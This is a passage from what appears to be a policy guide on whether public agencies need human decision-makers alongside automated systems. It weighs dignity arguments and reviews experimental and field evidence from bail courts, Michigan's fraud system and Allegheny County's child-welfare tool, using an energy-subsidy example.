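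| To be judged as an individual | Mostly no | In principle | Yes, if the machine has the relevant facts |
| To receive reasons from someone who can answer for them | Yes | Rarely | It could give reasons but not answer for them |
| To be judged by someone who could stand in one's place | Yes | Yes | No |

**Not being handled as an object.** *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a study of the roles that law gives to people in automated systems, connects this claim with the legal scholar Lee Bygrave, who feared that a person's "data shadow" would usurp the authority of the actual person. Part of the complaint was that such data are "often misleading", which is a point about accuracy. Leaving accuracy aside, the claim is that it is disrespectful to decide something important about people by machine, even when the data are right.

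Anyone who holds that claim consistently would also have to object when software renews a subsidy without human review, since it processes the household in exactly the same way, but hardly anyone does. Most people who find the claim attractive probably hold a narrower view, that it is disrespectful to *harm* someone by machine. That view is coherent, but the drafter should state it explicitly, because it supports human involvement in terminations and not in renewals.

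If dignity requires that people be heard, the agency owes them a hearing even if what they say changes nothing. Some readers will think such a hearing is a sham. A defender can reply that a household might use it to ask for more time or to object to the rule itself, and that officials who have to listen at least know whom they are hurting.

Whether a machine could provide the hearing depends on what "heard" means. If it means that the claimant's account can affect the result, current language models can do enough, because they can question a claimant, respond to an unexpected answer and change a recommendation because of it. If it means that someone grasped what losing the heating would be like, the drafter needs a view on whether software understands anything, and an impact assessment is not a good place to settle that question.

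Cen and Raghavan (2022) give the most developed version of the argument that dignity requires judging people as individuals, in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*. Their proposed right draws on dignity as recognition, which requires society to respect what is particular about each person, rather than inherent dignity, which everyone has regardless of what others think. A rule that software learns from data works well on average but fails for some people through no fault of their own, and nobody can identify all of them in advance. A decision-maker should therefore not presume that the rule fits the person being judged. Where the potential harm is high, it should presume that the person is an exception and act only once it is confident otherwise.

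None of this requires a human decision-maker. Cen and Raghavan would examine how far a rule takes account of the individual, how uncertain it is, and how much harm it could do. A caseworker following a checklist could fail this test, and software that detects uncertain cases and leaves them undecided might pass. If a machine never erred, there would be no wrongly treated exceptions to protect. Someone could still object to a correct result that rested on group statistics, such as a termination because most households on the street earn too much. The remedy is to require evidence about the household's own income, whether a person or a machine decides.

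**Reasons from someone who can answer for them.** Software can state reasons, but nobody can discipline it or call it before a parliamentary committee. A senior official could answer for the software's decisions without making each one, so the claim to reasons from someone accountable supports naming a responsible official more clearly than it supports requiring a caseworker's signature on every file. Crootof and colleagues warn that organisations sometimes place a person in the process merely to absorb blame, a role that two other researchers call a "liability sponge". A drafter who relies on accountability should check that the named official has enough power over the system to deserve the blame. The claim seldom covers approvals, except where approving one person means refusing another, as with the last place in a nursery.

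One dignity reason for requiring a human judge is that people should be judged by someone who could stand in their place. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) call this "role-reversibility" in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*. On their account, a judge who could also face judgment decides with the thought "there but for the grace of God", and the judgment becomes a form of self-rule. Their main example is the criminal jury. They add that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. In a sequel, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue that this reason would hold even if machines became better in every utilitarian sense.

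Of the five claims, this one leads most directly to a requirement that only a human could meet. It covers acquittals as well as convictions, and a machine couldn't satisfy it by being courteous. It is less clear how far the claim applies beyond the jury. Jurors come from the same public as the defendant. A caseworker may one day need help with heating bills, but a well-paid tribunal judge probably won't, so anyone defending the claim has to say how realistic the prospect of changing places must be.

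Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) raises a deeper objection in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*. On this view, role-reversibility serves substantive ends that a society with AI judges might achieve by other means, so only human judges need to be reversible. For instance, if the end is to stop judges from imposing burdens they would never have to bear, a machine with no interests of its own may not need that restraint. The defender would have to reply that the shared vulnerability matters in itself.

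### Huq's argument against a general right

Huq first argues that no decision is purely a machine's, because people choose the goals, data and design of every automated system. A right to a human decision therefore makes sense only as a right to have a person step in after the software has classified someone. Huq then tests four possible justifications for letting people claim that right against the state.

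The first is accuracy. Huq thinks the evidence generally favours machines on tasks that both people and machines can do, and doubts that human review will remove more errors than it adds. Huq treats errors that fall mainly on a disadvantaged group as a separate problem of equality, which a return to human decisions would not solve.

Huq next considers the interests of the person concerned in taking part and in reason-giving. He doubts that taking part has value for its own sake. He thinks the American right to a lawyer mainly protects the choice of a representative, even though it appears to be an example of such value. Human decisions are not always easier to understand either, since a criminal court can confuse a defendant as much as an algorithm can.

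Huq's most original point is that dignity may be a reason to prefer the machine. A welfare claimant who goes before an official has to reveal personal failings to a powerful stranger, who may rush the case or dislike the claimant. A machine is impersonal and does not judge anyone's character. Huq also suspects that the wish for a human is partly habit, and that what seems dehumanising now will seem "merely sensible and mundane" to our children.

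On giving reasons, Huq takes up a hard case. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the error came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it. Huq accepts that the case is troubling but gives three grounds for doubting that a right to human review is the remedy:

- Appeals also attract people whom the machine rightly refused. Huq calls them "Elizabeth Taylors", and expects wealth, class and know-how to predict who appeals better than the merits do.
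- Many benefit laws fix a closed list of relevant facts, so a claimant's further reasons cannot alter the result.
- If the system's data omit something important, correcting the system helps everyone, while correcting one case at a time may delay that repair.

The third possible justification is that a state should always act on reasons and treat people as individuals. Huq replies that officials often act without stating reasons, as when police stop someone in the street, and that the designers of software build their reasons into it beforehand. Software can also use facts about an individual, while officials often generalise. Huq concedes that statistics about a group are a poor basis for blaming someone for a past act, because a penalty that doesn't depend on what the person did won't deter anyone. But deterrence is the state's interest, and most public uses of machine learning make predictions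 rather than assign blame.

Last, Huq considers effects on society. Human involvement might slow the state down, guard against too much trust in machines, resist concentrations of power, or leave the law room to develop. Huq sympathises with some of these aims, but thinks an individual right serves them badly because it depends on who happens to use it. For example, frequent audits would guard against too much trust in machines more directly.

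Huq concludes that none of the four supports a general right. Huq argues that the proper limits on machine decisions are technical, and that a state should not use such decisions where it lacks good data or where the decision has an ethical component. Elsewhere Huq tentatively proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, the software must not rely on flawed training data and must meet common industry standards. Huq leaves what this right requires for due process, privacy and equality to later work.

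Cary Coglianese, a scholar of regulation, endorses the argument in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024). Coglianese adds that many people might prefer an automated process to one that treats them perfunctorily or makes them wait years.

Huq shows convincingly that a human process is not respectful merely because it is human. This is less damaging to a drafter than it first appears, because Huq argues against a general right to a human decision, and a rule about ending heating subsidies needs only a reason that holds for those decisions. The argument is also weaker on dignity than on accuracy. Huq offers no evidence that claimants feel less humiliated by machines, apart from suggestive examples such as a therapy chatbot whose users "don't feel judged". Huq also uses existing law as a rough guide to how much participation is worth, which a reformer has no reason to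 accept. In a footnote, Huq admits having no complete answer to the view that a state must give citizens a personal part in its decisions to have a moral claim to their allegiance.

If well-calibrated software correctly ends a family's subsidy without anyone hearing them, the agency has satisfied the proposed substitute, a right to a well-calibrated decision. Anyone who thinks the agency has still wronged the family has a dignity reason that this right does not meet.

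### Replies to Huq

Crootof and colleagues take no side on whether machines should decide, but they describe two forms of the dignity argument. In the strong form, a human's presence by itself makes a decision more humane. In the weak form, which they find "perhaps more palatable", the human helps by doing something useful, such as supplying context or giving the person a way to contest the result.

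The weak form invites Huq's question of whether something else could do the job better. The strong form avoids that question but implies too much. If a human's mere presence conveys respect, a clerk who approves a thousand terminations in a morning has respected a thousand households. Crootof and colleagues note that people in these roles may end up rubber-stamping decisions. A defender of the dignity reason therefore has to say that a human shows respect by *attending* to the person, which requires time and information.

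Some defenders treat the requirement as a matter of human rights. Crootof and colleagues report that some Europeans describe a human in the loop as a fundamental right, and Yuval Shany similarly writes of an emerging international right. If people have such a right, the burden is on an agency to justify each departure from it, and better average results may not be enough. But calling the requirement a right does not establish the moral claim behind it, so the drafter still has to choose one of the five claims and defend it.

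The legal philosopher Mireille Hildebrandt, whom Crootof and colleagues also discuss, gives a reason that holds however accurate the machine is. Any calculation about a person could be done in several ways and produce several different identities, and treating one of them as the truth diminishes the person's agency. But this reason supports a right to challenge the calculation or to have it done differently. Hildebrandt explicitly includes being "computed in alternative ways", so a second machine might sometimes be enough.

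Mercy is a better test of whether the human is indispensable. Huq observes that nobody has a right to mercy, so the hope for it cannot justify a right to a human decision. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez argue that mercy is central to a humane legal system and impossible, even in principle, to automate. Both could be right, because a legislature can require human decisions to keep mercy possible without giving anyone a right to it. This argument does not apply where the law gives the official no discretion. If the subsidy ends at a fixed income, for example, a caseworker could show mercy only by breaking the rule.

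Adams-Prassl's *The Right to a Human Decision* (2026) is harsher about the right in Article 22 of the GDPR. It reviews the motives for the right, from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and concludes that the right "has failed on all counts". Adams-Prassl would protect human agency rather than human decisions as such, with people involved "before, after, and above the loop". For a benefits agency, that might mean consulting claimants about the software's design, hearing their appeals, and giving a manager the power to withdraw the software.

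Even if Article 22 failed, that alone would not refute a dignity reason, because the article leaves so much room for perfunctory approval. But the proposal raises a useful question about where in the process a person has to be. An appeal can satisfy the claim to be heard, and a manager who oversees the system can answer for its reasons. Role-reversibility, however, concerns whoever passes judgment, so consultation or supervision would not satisfy it.

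### How people experience machine decisions

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, ran two experiments with American participants. In September 2020, 1,710 people each read a story about John Smith, who wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a drug charge, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. John always lost, but the researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether he had a hearing, and whether anyone could follow the reasoning. In a hearing before the algorithm, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. The stories presented both the human and the algorithm as highly competent.

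Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. In March 2021 the researchers repeated the experiment with 5,086 people, using only the bail story.

| Change to the story | Effect on fairness rating, first study | Effect, second study |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.466 | −0.578 |
| John has a hearing | +0.297 | +0.287 |
| The reasoning is easy to follow | +0.305 | +0.295 |

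People rated the algorithm about half a point less fair than the human. The gap was not detectably larger in a case about a prison sentence than in one about a camera, which is surprising if people mainly object to machines making grave moral judgments. A hearing improved the algorithm's rating about as much as the human's. In the second study, an algorithm that held a hearing and reasoned intelligibly scored about as well as a human who did neither.

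Chen and colleagues also estimated why people preferred the human. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for about 29 per cent of the gap, beliefs about thoroughness for 27 per cent, the sense that the decision-maker understood John's perspective for 12 per cent, and John's opportunity to voice his arguments for only 2 per cent. On these figures, doubt about the machine's competence accounts for much of what looks like a concern for dignity. The estimates assume, roughly, that no hidden trait of the participants shaped both their beliefs and their ratings, which is a strong assumption that the researchers could not verify. About 30 per cent of the gap remains unexplained, and a plain preference for a human could account for some of that.

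A German experiment comes closer to the decisions of a benefits agency. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, showed 4,250 people three public decisions, about an asylum seeker's transfer to another city, a nursery place and admission to a master's degree. Either an official or an automated system decided. Participants saw one of five kinds of explanation:

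- no reasons
- a bare statement that the decision followed the applicable regulations
- the general criteria
- the criteria with an account of how they led to the result in this case
- the criteria with an account of what would have changed the result.

People again rated human decisions as fairer overall. Giving reasons specific to the case improved the ratings of both human and automated decisions, but it helped the automated ones more and in some cases effectively closed the gap. This matters to a drafter whose dignity reason is that people deserve an explanation, because it suggests that software that gives proper explanations could satisfy much of that demand.

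In both experiments people judged what happened to a stranger. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 American job seekers which hiring system they would want to judge *them*. Each made eight choices between two systems. The researchers independently varied who decided, what share of qualified applicants the system wrongly rejected (10, 20 or 30 per cent), and whether the system offered an explanation, an opt-out, an appeal to a human or an independent audit for bias.

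| Feature of the hiring system | Increase in the chance that a job seeker chose it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A human decides after AI suggestions | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30 to 10 per cent | 28.5 |
| A human decides after AI screening | 25.7 |
| Appeal to a human | 15.6 |
| Opt-out to a human from the start | 12.9 |
| Explanation | 12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |

People valued having a human involved about as much as eliminating two-thirds of the wrongful rejections. If people valued the appeal only for correcting errors, they should value it more as errors become more common. Wang and colleagues tested this and found that the appeal's value stayed within a narrow range they had set in advance, as did the values of the opt-out and the audit. They also found no support for the error-correction explanation of why people value human involvement, but they could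 not show that this value held steady.

This is the best recent evidence that people care about procedure for its own sake, and it complicates the Chen result. Participants strongly preferred a human even when they knew each system's error rate, so doubts about the machine's overall accuracy cannot easily explain the whole preference. This isn't proof, because participants never considered a perfect machine. Even the best system wrongly rejected one qualified applicant in ten. Participants may have pictured themselves as that applicant, and an appeal would then look valuable at any error rate. Hiring by private firms may also differ from benefits decisions, because a benefits claimant usually cannot apply elsewhere.

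People don't always prefer human decision-makers. Henning and Langenbach cite studies in which people preferred automated decisions, including some on traffic control and university admissions. Crootof and colleagues cite an experiment in which decisions seemed less legitimate as AI played a larger part. Whether the data had been gathered for that decision or bought from an aggregator had a much larger effect. An agency worried about respect might therefore do more good by changing its data sources than by adding a human reviewer.

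### What these feelings can prove

Feelings bear on some dignity claims more directly than on others. Whether an act is disrespectful depends partly on what people understand it to mean, much as whether a word is an insult depends on the language. If most claimants read an automatic refusal as contempt, an agency that knows this and keeps issuing them is showing a kind of contempt. Surveys are good evidence of how claimants read these refusals, but much weaker evidence of whether a caseworker could really be in the claimant's position, which depends on the caseworker's own life.

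Even for disrespect, the evidence doesn't settle the matter. People may rate a process as unfair because they wrongly believe it is inaccurate, in which case the remedy is better information. They may also rate a sham as fair. Crootof and colleagues point out that a human could make a decision *appear* more legitimate whether or not the reasons they give are accurate. A clerk who telephones each household, listens warmly and then presses the button regardless of what they say might raise satisfaction while treating people worse than an openly automated process would. If Huq is right about habit, the ratings will shift as people get used to machines, but any wrong might remain.

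An agency could collect better evidence than the existing studies offer by surveying claimants who have been through both processes, including those who won and those who lost. It could also tell some participants that the reviewer almost never changes a result. If their approval then drops sharply, they valued the prospect of correction or a real exchange, which a rule that guarantees only a human presence would not give them.

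### When officials offend dignity too

A claimant may wait months to meet an official who reads from a script and then wrongly refuses the claim. The strongest part of Huq's case is that all of this can offend dignity too. Defenders of a human-decision requirement often overlook such treatment and compare a cold machine with an attentive official.

The objection succeeds against any rule that requires only that a human decide. It is weaker against a rule that specifies what the human must do, because the dignity reason for excluding a machine then also excludes an official who merely follows a script. If the agency owes the household a hearing, a caseworker who may not depart from the checklist has not provided one. The drafter should welcome this consequence and write the conditions the official must meet into the rule.

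Waiting is harder to deal with, because the rule may cause it. Suppose the agency staffs 1,000 hearings a year by moving people from the desk that handles new applications. Existing recipients get their hearing, while new applicants wait longer in the cold and hear from nobody. Both groups have a claim to respect, so the drafter cannot count dignity only as a reason for the rule. Continuing payments until the hearing protects existing recipients from the delay but doesn't help new applicants, who need a deadline or extra staff.

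Refusing a household by honest mistake after a fair hearing harms it but does not necessarily insult it. An agency that knows its process makes many such mistakes and does not fix it, however, is treating the people it refuses as expendable, whether officials or software make the mistakes. The drafter should still count each wrongful refusal once, under errors, and reserve the dignity reason for the agency's indifference. Otherwise the same refusal counts twice when someone weighs or prices the effects.

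### Rewriting a vague statement

A typical draft might read:

> Automated decisions are incompatible with human dignity. A human being must therefore make every decision about a household's energy subsidy.

A reader cannot tell which claim this makes. It appears to condemn automatic renewals, and a clerk with a rubber stamp would satisfy it. A more precise version might read:

> Before the agency ends a household's subsidy, a caseworker must speak with the household and listen to its objections. We would require this even if the software made no mistakes. Ending the subsidy may leave people without heating, and whoever ends it should have to hear them and answer for the decision in person. The requirement does not cover renewals, because they take nothing away. A conversation with software would not meet the requirement, because software cannot bear responsibility for the result. The caseworker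 must have the time and authority to postpone or reverse the termination, and payments continue until the conversation takes place.

This version combines only two of the five claims, being heard and receiving reasons from someone who can answer for them. It also makes clear that a dignity reason rests on factual assumptions. If an audit found that caseworkers never postponed or reversed anything, because their managers discouraged it, the agency would not be keeping the promise in the statement, however many conversations took place.

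A critic can now attack a particular sentence. The weakest is probably the one requiring someone to answer "in person", since a senior official could take responsibility for the whole system without meeting any of the households. The drafter has to reply that responsibility at that distance is too easy to bear, which will persuade only some readers.

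## Comparing the accuracy of human, automated and mixed decisions

A drafter who claims that caseworkers will catch the software's mistakes needs to support the claim with a comparison of error rates. An argument based on dignity is not about error rates.

The comparison should cover people deciding alone, software deciding alone, and the mixed decision that the rule would produce, because leaving one out is misleading. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out that software can predict better than judges without improving their decisions, because the judges may disregard it.

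### Setting up the comparison

The table below adds a third arrangement to the energy-subsidy example. It assumes that caseworkers deciding all 10,000 cases without the software would wrongly end 120 subsidies and wrongly continue 500.

| Who decides | Wrongful denials | Wrongful grants | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 200 | 300 | 95.0% |
| Software, with a caseworker confirming each termination | 140 | 330 | 95.3% |
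| Caseworkers alone | 120 | 500 | 93.8% |

The accuracy figures in the last column are nearly useless. Only 1,100 of the 10,000 households no longer qualify, so an agency that never ended a subsidy would be 89 per cent accurate. The real choice is between the wrongful denials and wrongful grants in the other two columns. Moving from the mixed arrangement to caseworkers alone would result in 20 fewer wrongful denials but 170 more wrongful grants.

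A caseworker who reviews only terminations can only turn them into renewals, so this one-sided review cannot add wrongful denials or remove wrongful grants, however well or badly the caseworker does it. The important measure is how many wrongful denials the review prevents for each wrongful grant it adds, which here is two.

A fair comparison of human, automated and mixed decisions requires comparable cases. Agencies tend to send difficult cases to people and simple ones to software, which makes people look less accurate than they are. To avoid this, the analyst can either have all three arrangements decide the same cases or assign cases to them at random.

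The analyst also needs a standard of correctness that doesn't favour one side. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on testing AI for public services, counts an output as correct if it matches labels that people assigned, but acknowledges that some of those labels may be wrong. If the standard is whatever a caseworker decided, the caseworker's mistakes count as correct. A better approach is for experienced staff to re-examine a random sample of cases with all the documents, without knowing who or what made the first decision. States do something similar for SNAP, America's food assistance programme. They recheck a random sample of cases for payments that were too high or too low, and sample refusals and terminations separately.

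Vendors often quote a different figure, the "area under the curve" or AUC. It is the chance that the software gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen person who goes on to misbehave than to one who doesn't. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect predictor 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report values from 0.64 to 0.73 for six tools used before trial, which is useful but far from perfect. An agency can't work out from the AUC how many people the tool would wrong, because that depends on the score at which someone decides to act.

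### The selective labels problem

A bail judge decides whether an arrested person goes home or stays in jail before trial. Researchers can identify a wrongful release when the defendant misses a court date or is arrested again, but they can't identify a wrongful detention because they can't observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The decision being studied therefore determines which outcomes researchers can observe, which they call the selective labels problem.

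The problem matters most when the software and the judge disagree. Suppose the software would have released a defendant the judge jailed. An analyst might assume that this person would have behaved like released defendants of the same age with the same charge and record. But the judge may have noticed something missing from the data, such as a threat shouted in the courtroom. If judges often act on such information, and are right to, the assumption makes the software look safer than it is.

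The problem is usually milder in benefits decisions. An investigator can establish later whether a household qualified for a subsidy, but no one can observe how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. However, agencies rarely investigate their own refusals and mostly learn of wrongful denials from people who appeal. An agency that relies on records of appeals will overestimate the accuracy of its refusals. When an agency predicts behaviour, such as when it decides which families to investigate for neglect, the problem is as severe as it is with jailed defendants.

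### Three studies of bail

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues compared New York judges with a machine-learning model. To address the problem of selective labels, the researchers relied on the fact that judges differ in leniency and receive cases more or less at random. Defendants released by lenient judges show how some of those jailed by strict judges would have behaved. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers tried a range of assumptions.

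They estimated that following the model could cut crime, mainly missed court dates, by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without more crime. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges gave too much weight to the current charge, tending to release high-risk people charged with something minor and to treat low-risk people charged with something serious as dangerous. A model trained only to imitate the judges also reduced crime more than the judges did, which suggests that part of the judges' problem was inconsistency.

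These simulations compare software alone with people alone. No judge saw the model's predictions, so the study cannot show what would happen if judges had to approve them.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who saw a software recommendation and could override it. Their data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. They compared each judge's results with what the software would have achieved while releasing the same share of defendants. Holding that share fixed separates skill from leniency. It also captures both kinds of error, because each additional risky defendant released means one more harmless defendant jailed.

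To estimate the software's results, they again relied on near-random assignment. In an illustrative example, the software would release all defendants with low scores. One judge releases 80 per cent of this group, and 14 per cent of those released miss court or are arrested again. Another judge releases 90 per cent, and the rate is 15 per cent. Extending this trend suggests a rate of 16 per cent if the whole group were released. The method depends on that extrapolation being right, although many judges in the city released so many people that it did not have to go far.

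Judges overrode 12 per cent of recommendations to release and 54 per cent of recommendations to detain. On average, their overrides raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the software would have done alone, and the other 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent of judges chose their overrides no better than chance. The judges who did better than the software had about as many years of experience as the others but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

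Only the third study covers human, automated and mixed decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge either releases an arrested person on a signed promise or demands cash bail. In randomly selected cases, the judge received a recommendation along with the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on age and criminal history.

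Randomisation deals neatly with selective labels when the comparison is between judges with and without the score. Imagine 1,000 cases of each kind:

| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released on a promise | 750 | 720 |
| Released and returned to court | 600 | 585 |
| Released and did not return | 150 | 135 |

Judges with the score made 15 fewer risky releases. Both groups should contain about the same number of people who would have returned if released, although nobody knows that number. The judges with the score released 15 fewer of these people, so they must have made 15 more needless demands for cash, which leaves the total number of errors unchanged.

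The actual trial had similar results. In interim data on 1,891 cases, the score did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. Judges disagreed with the recommendation in about 30 per cent of cases when they had not seen it and about 25 per cent when they had.

Software alone did not decide any defendant's case in the trial, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could calculate only a range for how many errors it would have made. The range was narrow enough to show that following the recommendations alone would have produced more errors than the judges made, for both missed court dates and new violent crimes. A large language model also did worse than the judge, but that test dates from 2024 and is poor evidence about current models.

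Software beat most judges in one place and lost to them in another, but the tools, courts and tests all differed. In the Dane County cases that judges decided without the score, they demanded cash from 25 per cent of people, while the software would have demanded it from 36 per cent. Many of the software's errors were needless demands for cash, so some of its poor performance may reflect a strict cut-off, which an official could change, rather than an inability to tell risky defendants from safe ones. Angelova and colleagues removed that difference by comparing software and judges at the same release rate. A drafter who cites either study should say which comparison it made.

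Other research on courts is also mixed. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a reanalysis of the New York data by Ashesh Rambachan, who estimated that at least 20 per cent of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Letting software make the decisions on which judges erred systematically clearly improved outcomes, but letting it make all the decisions did so only under some assumptions about how to weigh jail against crime.

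### Do people add anything to current AI?

The bail tools are mostly simple formulas from the 2010s. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is broader, pooling more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by a small but statistically clear 0.23 standard deviations. Combining them improved results when people were better than the AI at the task and worsened results when the AI was better.

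This is a problem for a rule that requires a human decision-maker for the sake of accuracy, because an agency usually buys software believing that it outperforms staff. If it does, these experiments suggest that staff review will on average lose some of the gain. If it doesn't, the agency has good reason to keep people and little reason to buy the software.

Most of those experiments predate generative AI. The same team's update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers only experiments with generative AI and draws on 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse by 0.35 than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. The first comparison suggests that giving caseworkers AI would probably help them. The second is relevant to whether an agency should require a caseworker, but it uses only 171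 results because most of the experiments didn't test the AI alone.

The findings also call for caution because AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, while the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. The results varied enormously between experiments, which covered speed and creativity as well as accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues also measure overall performance, while an agency might accept a lower total score to prevent wrongful denials. A rule that sends only terminations to a caseworker makes that trade-off, and an average over unrelated tasks cannot show whether it is worthwhile.

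More encouragingly, the update found that combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that a caseworker should do something the software cannot, such as telephone the household, instead of repeating the software's calculation.

There is much less direct evidence on public benefits. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a study of access to SNAP, mentions a randomised trial of chatbots for caseworkers. The chatbots helped with factual questions when their answers were accurate, but this doesn't show how well caseworkers did when the answers were wrong. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) is a simulation, not a trial with real claimants. For courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. There seems to be no published comparison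 of human, automated and mixed decisions about a public benefit using current AI, so an agency that wants to rely on one will probably have to run it.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to find fraud. It looked for discrepancies between what claimants and employers had reported, and it could issue a finding of fraud without anyone checking. In 2017, the agency published a review of its findings. Of about 40,000 findings that the system had made alone, 85 per cent were wrong. Of about 22,600 that had some human involvement, 44 per cent were wrong.

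These figures don't establish that involving a person halves the error rate, because the two groups contained different cases and nobody assigned them at random. If staff mainly handled cases with stronger evidence, their error rate would have been lower even if they had added nothing. "Some human involvement" could also mean anything from a proper investigation to clicking a button. The review covered only people the agency had accused, so it cannot show how much fraud each process missed.

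The more useful figure is the 44 per cent of fraud accusations that were false even with a person involved. The Michigan case supports a rule against issuing such accusations automatically, but it also shows that the error rate can remain very high with a person somewhere in the process.

### Allegheny County's miscalculated scores

The best evidence for human review comes from an accident with a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In August 2016 the county gave its hotline staff the tool, which scores each call from 1 to 20 for the risk that the children will later need a placement outside the home or be the subject of another call. Staff decide whether to send someone to investigate, but they need a supervisor's approval to skip an investigation if the placement score is 18 or higher.

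A fault caused the system to miscalculate some inputs, often by reading a family's history as zero. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with those staff had seen. If staff had followed the displayed scores blindly, calls with the same displayed score would have been equally likely to be investigated, whatever their recalculated scores.

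Staff did not rely only on the displayed score. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher and around 30 per cent of the rest. Investigators then opened a case or provided services in more than half of the underscored calls they looked into, compared with 15 per cent of the others, so the staff's suspicions seem to have been sound.

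Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high than scores that were too low. They investigated 66 per cent of all calls that the software marked for mandatory investigation, and 57 per cent of those it had marked by mistake. Below the highest scores, the researchers saw no similarly clear pattern when the software overstated the risk. The staff's vigilance therefore did more to protect children whom the software had overlooked than to spare families needless investigation.

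The study judges correctness by the score that the tool should have shown, but even a properly calculated score can be wrong about a family. Many of the miscalculations were also small. Selective labels affect the check on results, since nobody knows what an investigator would have found in the calls that staff screened out. Still, the study observed trained staff making real decisions, which most laboratory studies cannot do.

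De-Arteaga and colleagues think several conditions helped. Staff could hear the caller's account and had time to look up the family's correct records themselves. They had also learned the job before the tool arrived and were free to disagree with it. The study did not test these conditions separately. The condition about earlier experience is worrying because staff hired after the tool arrives may never learn to work without it.

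### Why reviewers miss errors

"Automation bias" covers two kinds of mistake. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the system raised no alert. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite contrary evidence. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research suggesting that complex tasks and time pressure increase over-reliance, and both are common in benefits offices. The opposite fault, "algorithm aversion", is ignoring a system's good advice, often after seeing it make a mistake.

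People may also follow a recommendation because it protects them. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases. Albright suggests that recommendations change what a judge risks in making a decision, presumably because a judge who releases someone on the software's advice has less to fear if the release goes badly. Training in how the software works would not remove that incentive.

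Green makes the general case against relying on reviewers, and sorts the 41 surveyed policies into 20 that restrict solely automated decisions, 14 that stress human discretion, and seven that ask for "meaningful" human input. All 41 are based on the assumption that people can tell when software is wrong and will then do something better.

Green argues that most evidence contradicts this. People often follow bad advice and reject good advice. Explaining the software's reasoning can make people trust it more even when it is wrong, and training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. People may also give more weight to whatever the software measures. In simulated sentencing, for example, a risk score led people to give risk more weight relative to other considerations.

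An agency adopts software because it predicts better than its staff, then asks the same staff to judge the software's predictions. Green thinks judging a prediction is harder than making one.

Green's second criticism is that a nominal reviewer can shield a bad system. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a facial-recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the officers who had used it. The chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Disciplining a detective did not change the decision to buy and use such a system. Similarly, in *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed a risk score in sentencing because judges kept their discretion, and it upheld the sentence because the score had not changed it. Green replies that a score has no purpose if it must not change a sentence.

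Green would put the burden on the institution, in two stages:

- The agency first justifies in writing why software is suitable for the decision at all, and shows by experiment that the proposed reviewers can oversee it. The tests begin with ordinary people in a laboratory and move on to practitioners. Monitoring continues after launch.
- The public or an elected body then reviews the justification, and the agency may not use the software without approval. A city council could do this locally. National agencies could adapt the American procedure of publishing a proposed rule and answering comments.

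Under Green's scheme, software should decide mostly alone only where it has proved reliable and the decision needs little discretion. People should decide alone where the software is unreliable and discretion matters. In the remaining cases, people should also decide alone by default, unless research shows that the software helps them. An energy subsidy with a fixed income limit needs little discretion, so decisions about it could be mostly automated once the software had passed its tests.

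It is right to demand this of anyone who offers human review as a safeguard. But the default favors human decision-makers too much. An agency whose caseworkers make many mistakes could keep them without running any experiment, but couldn't use better software until it was approved. The existing process should have to pass the same test.

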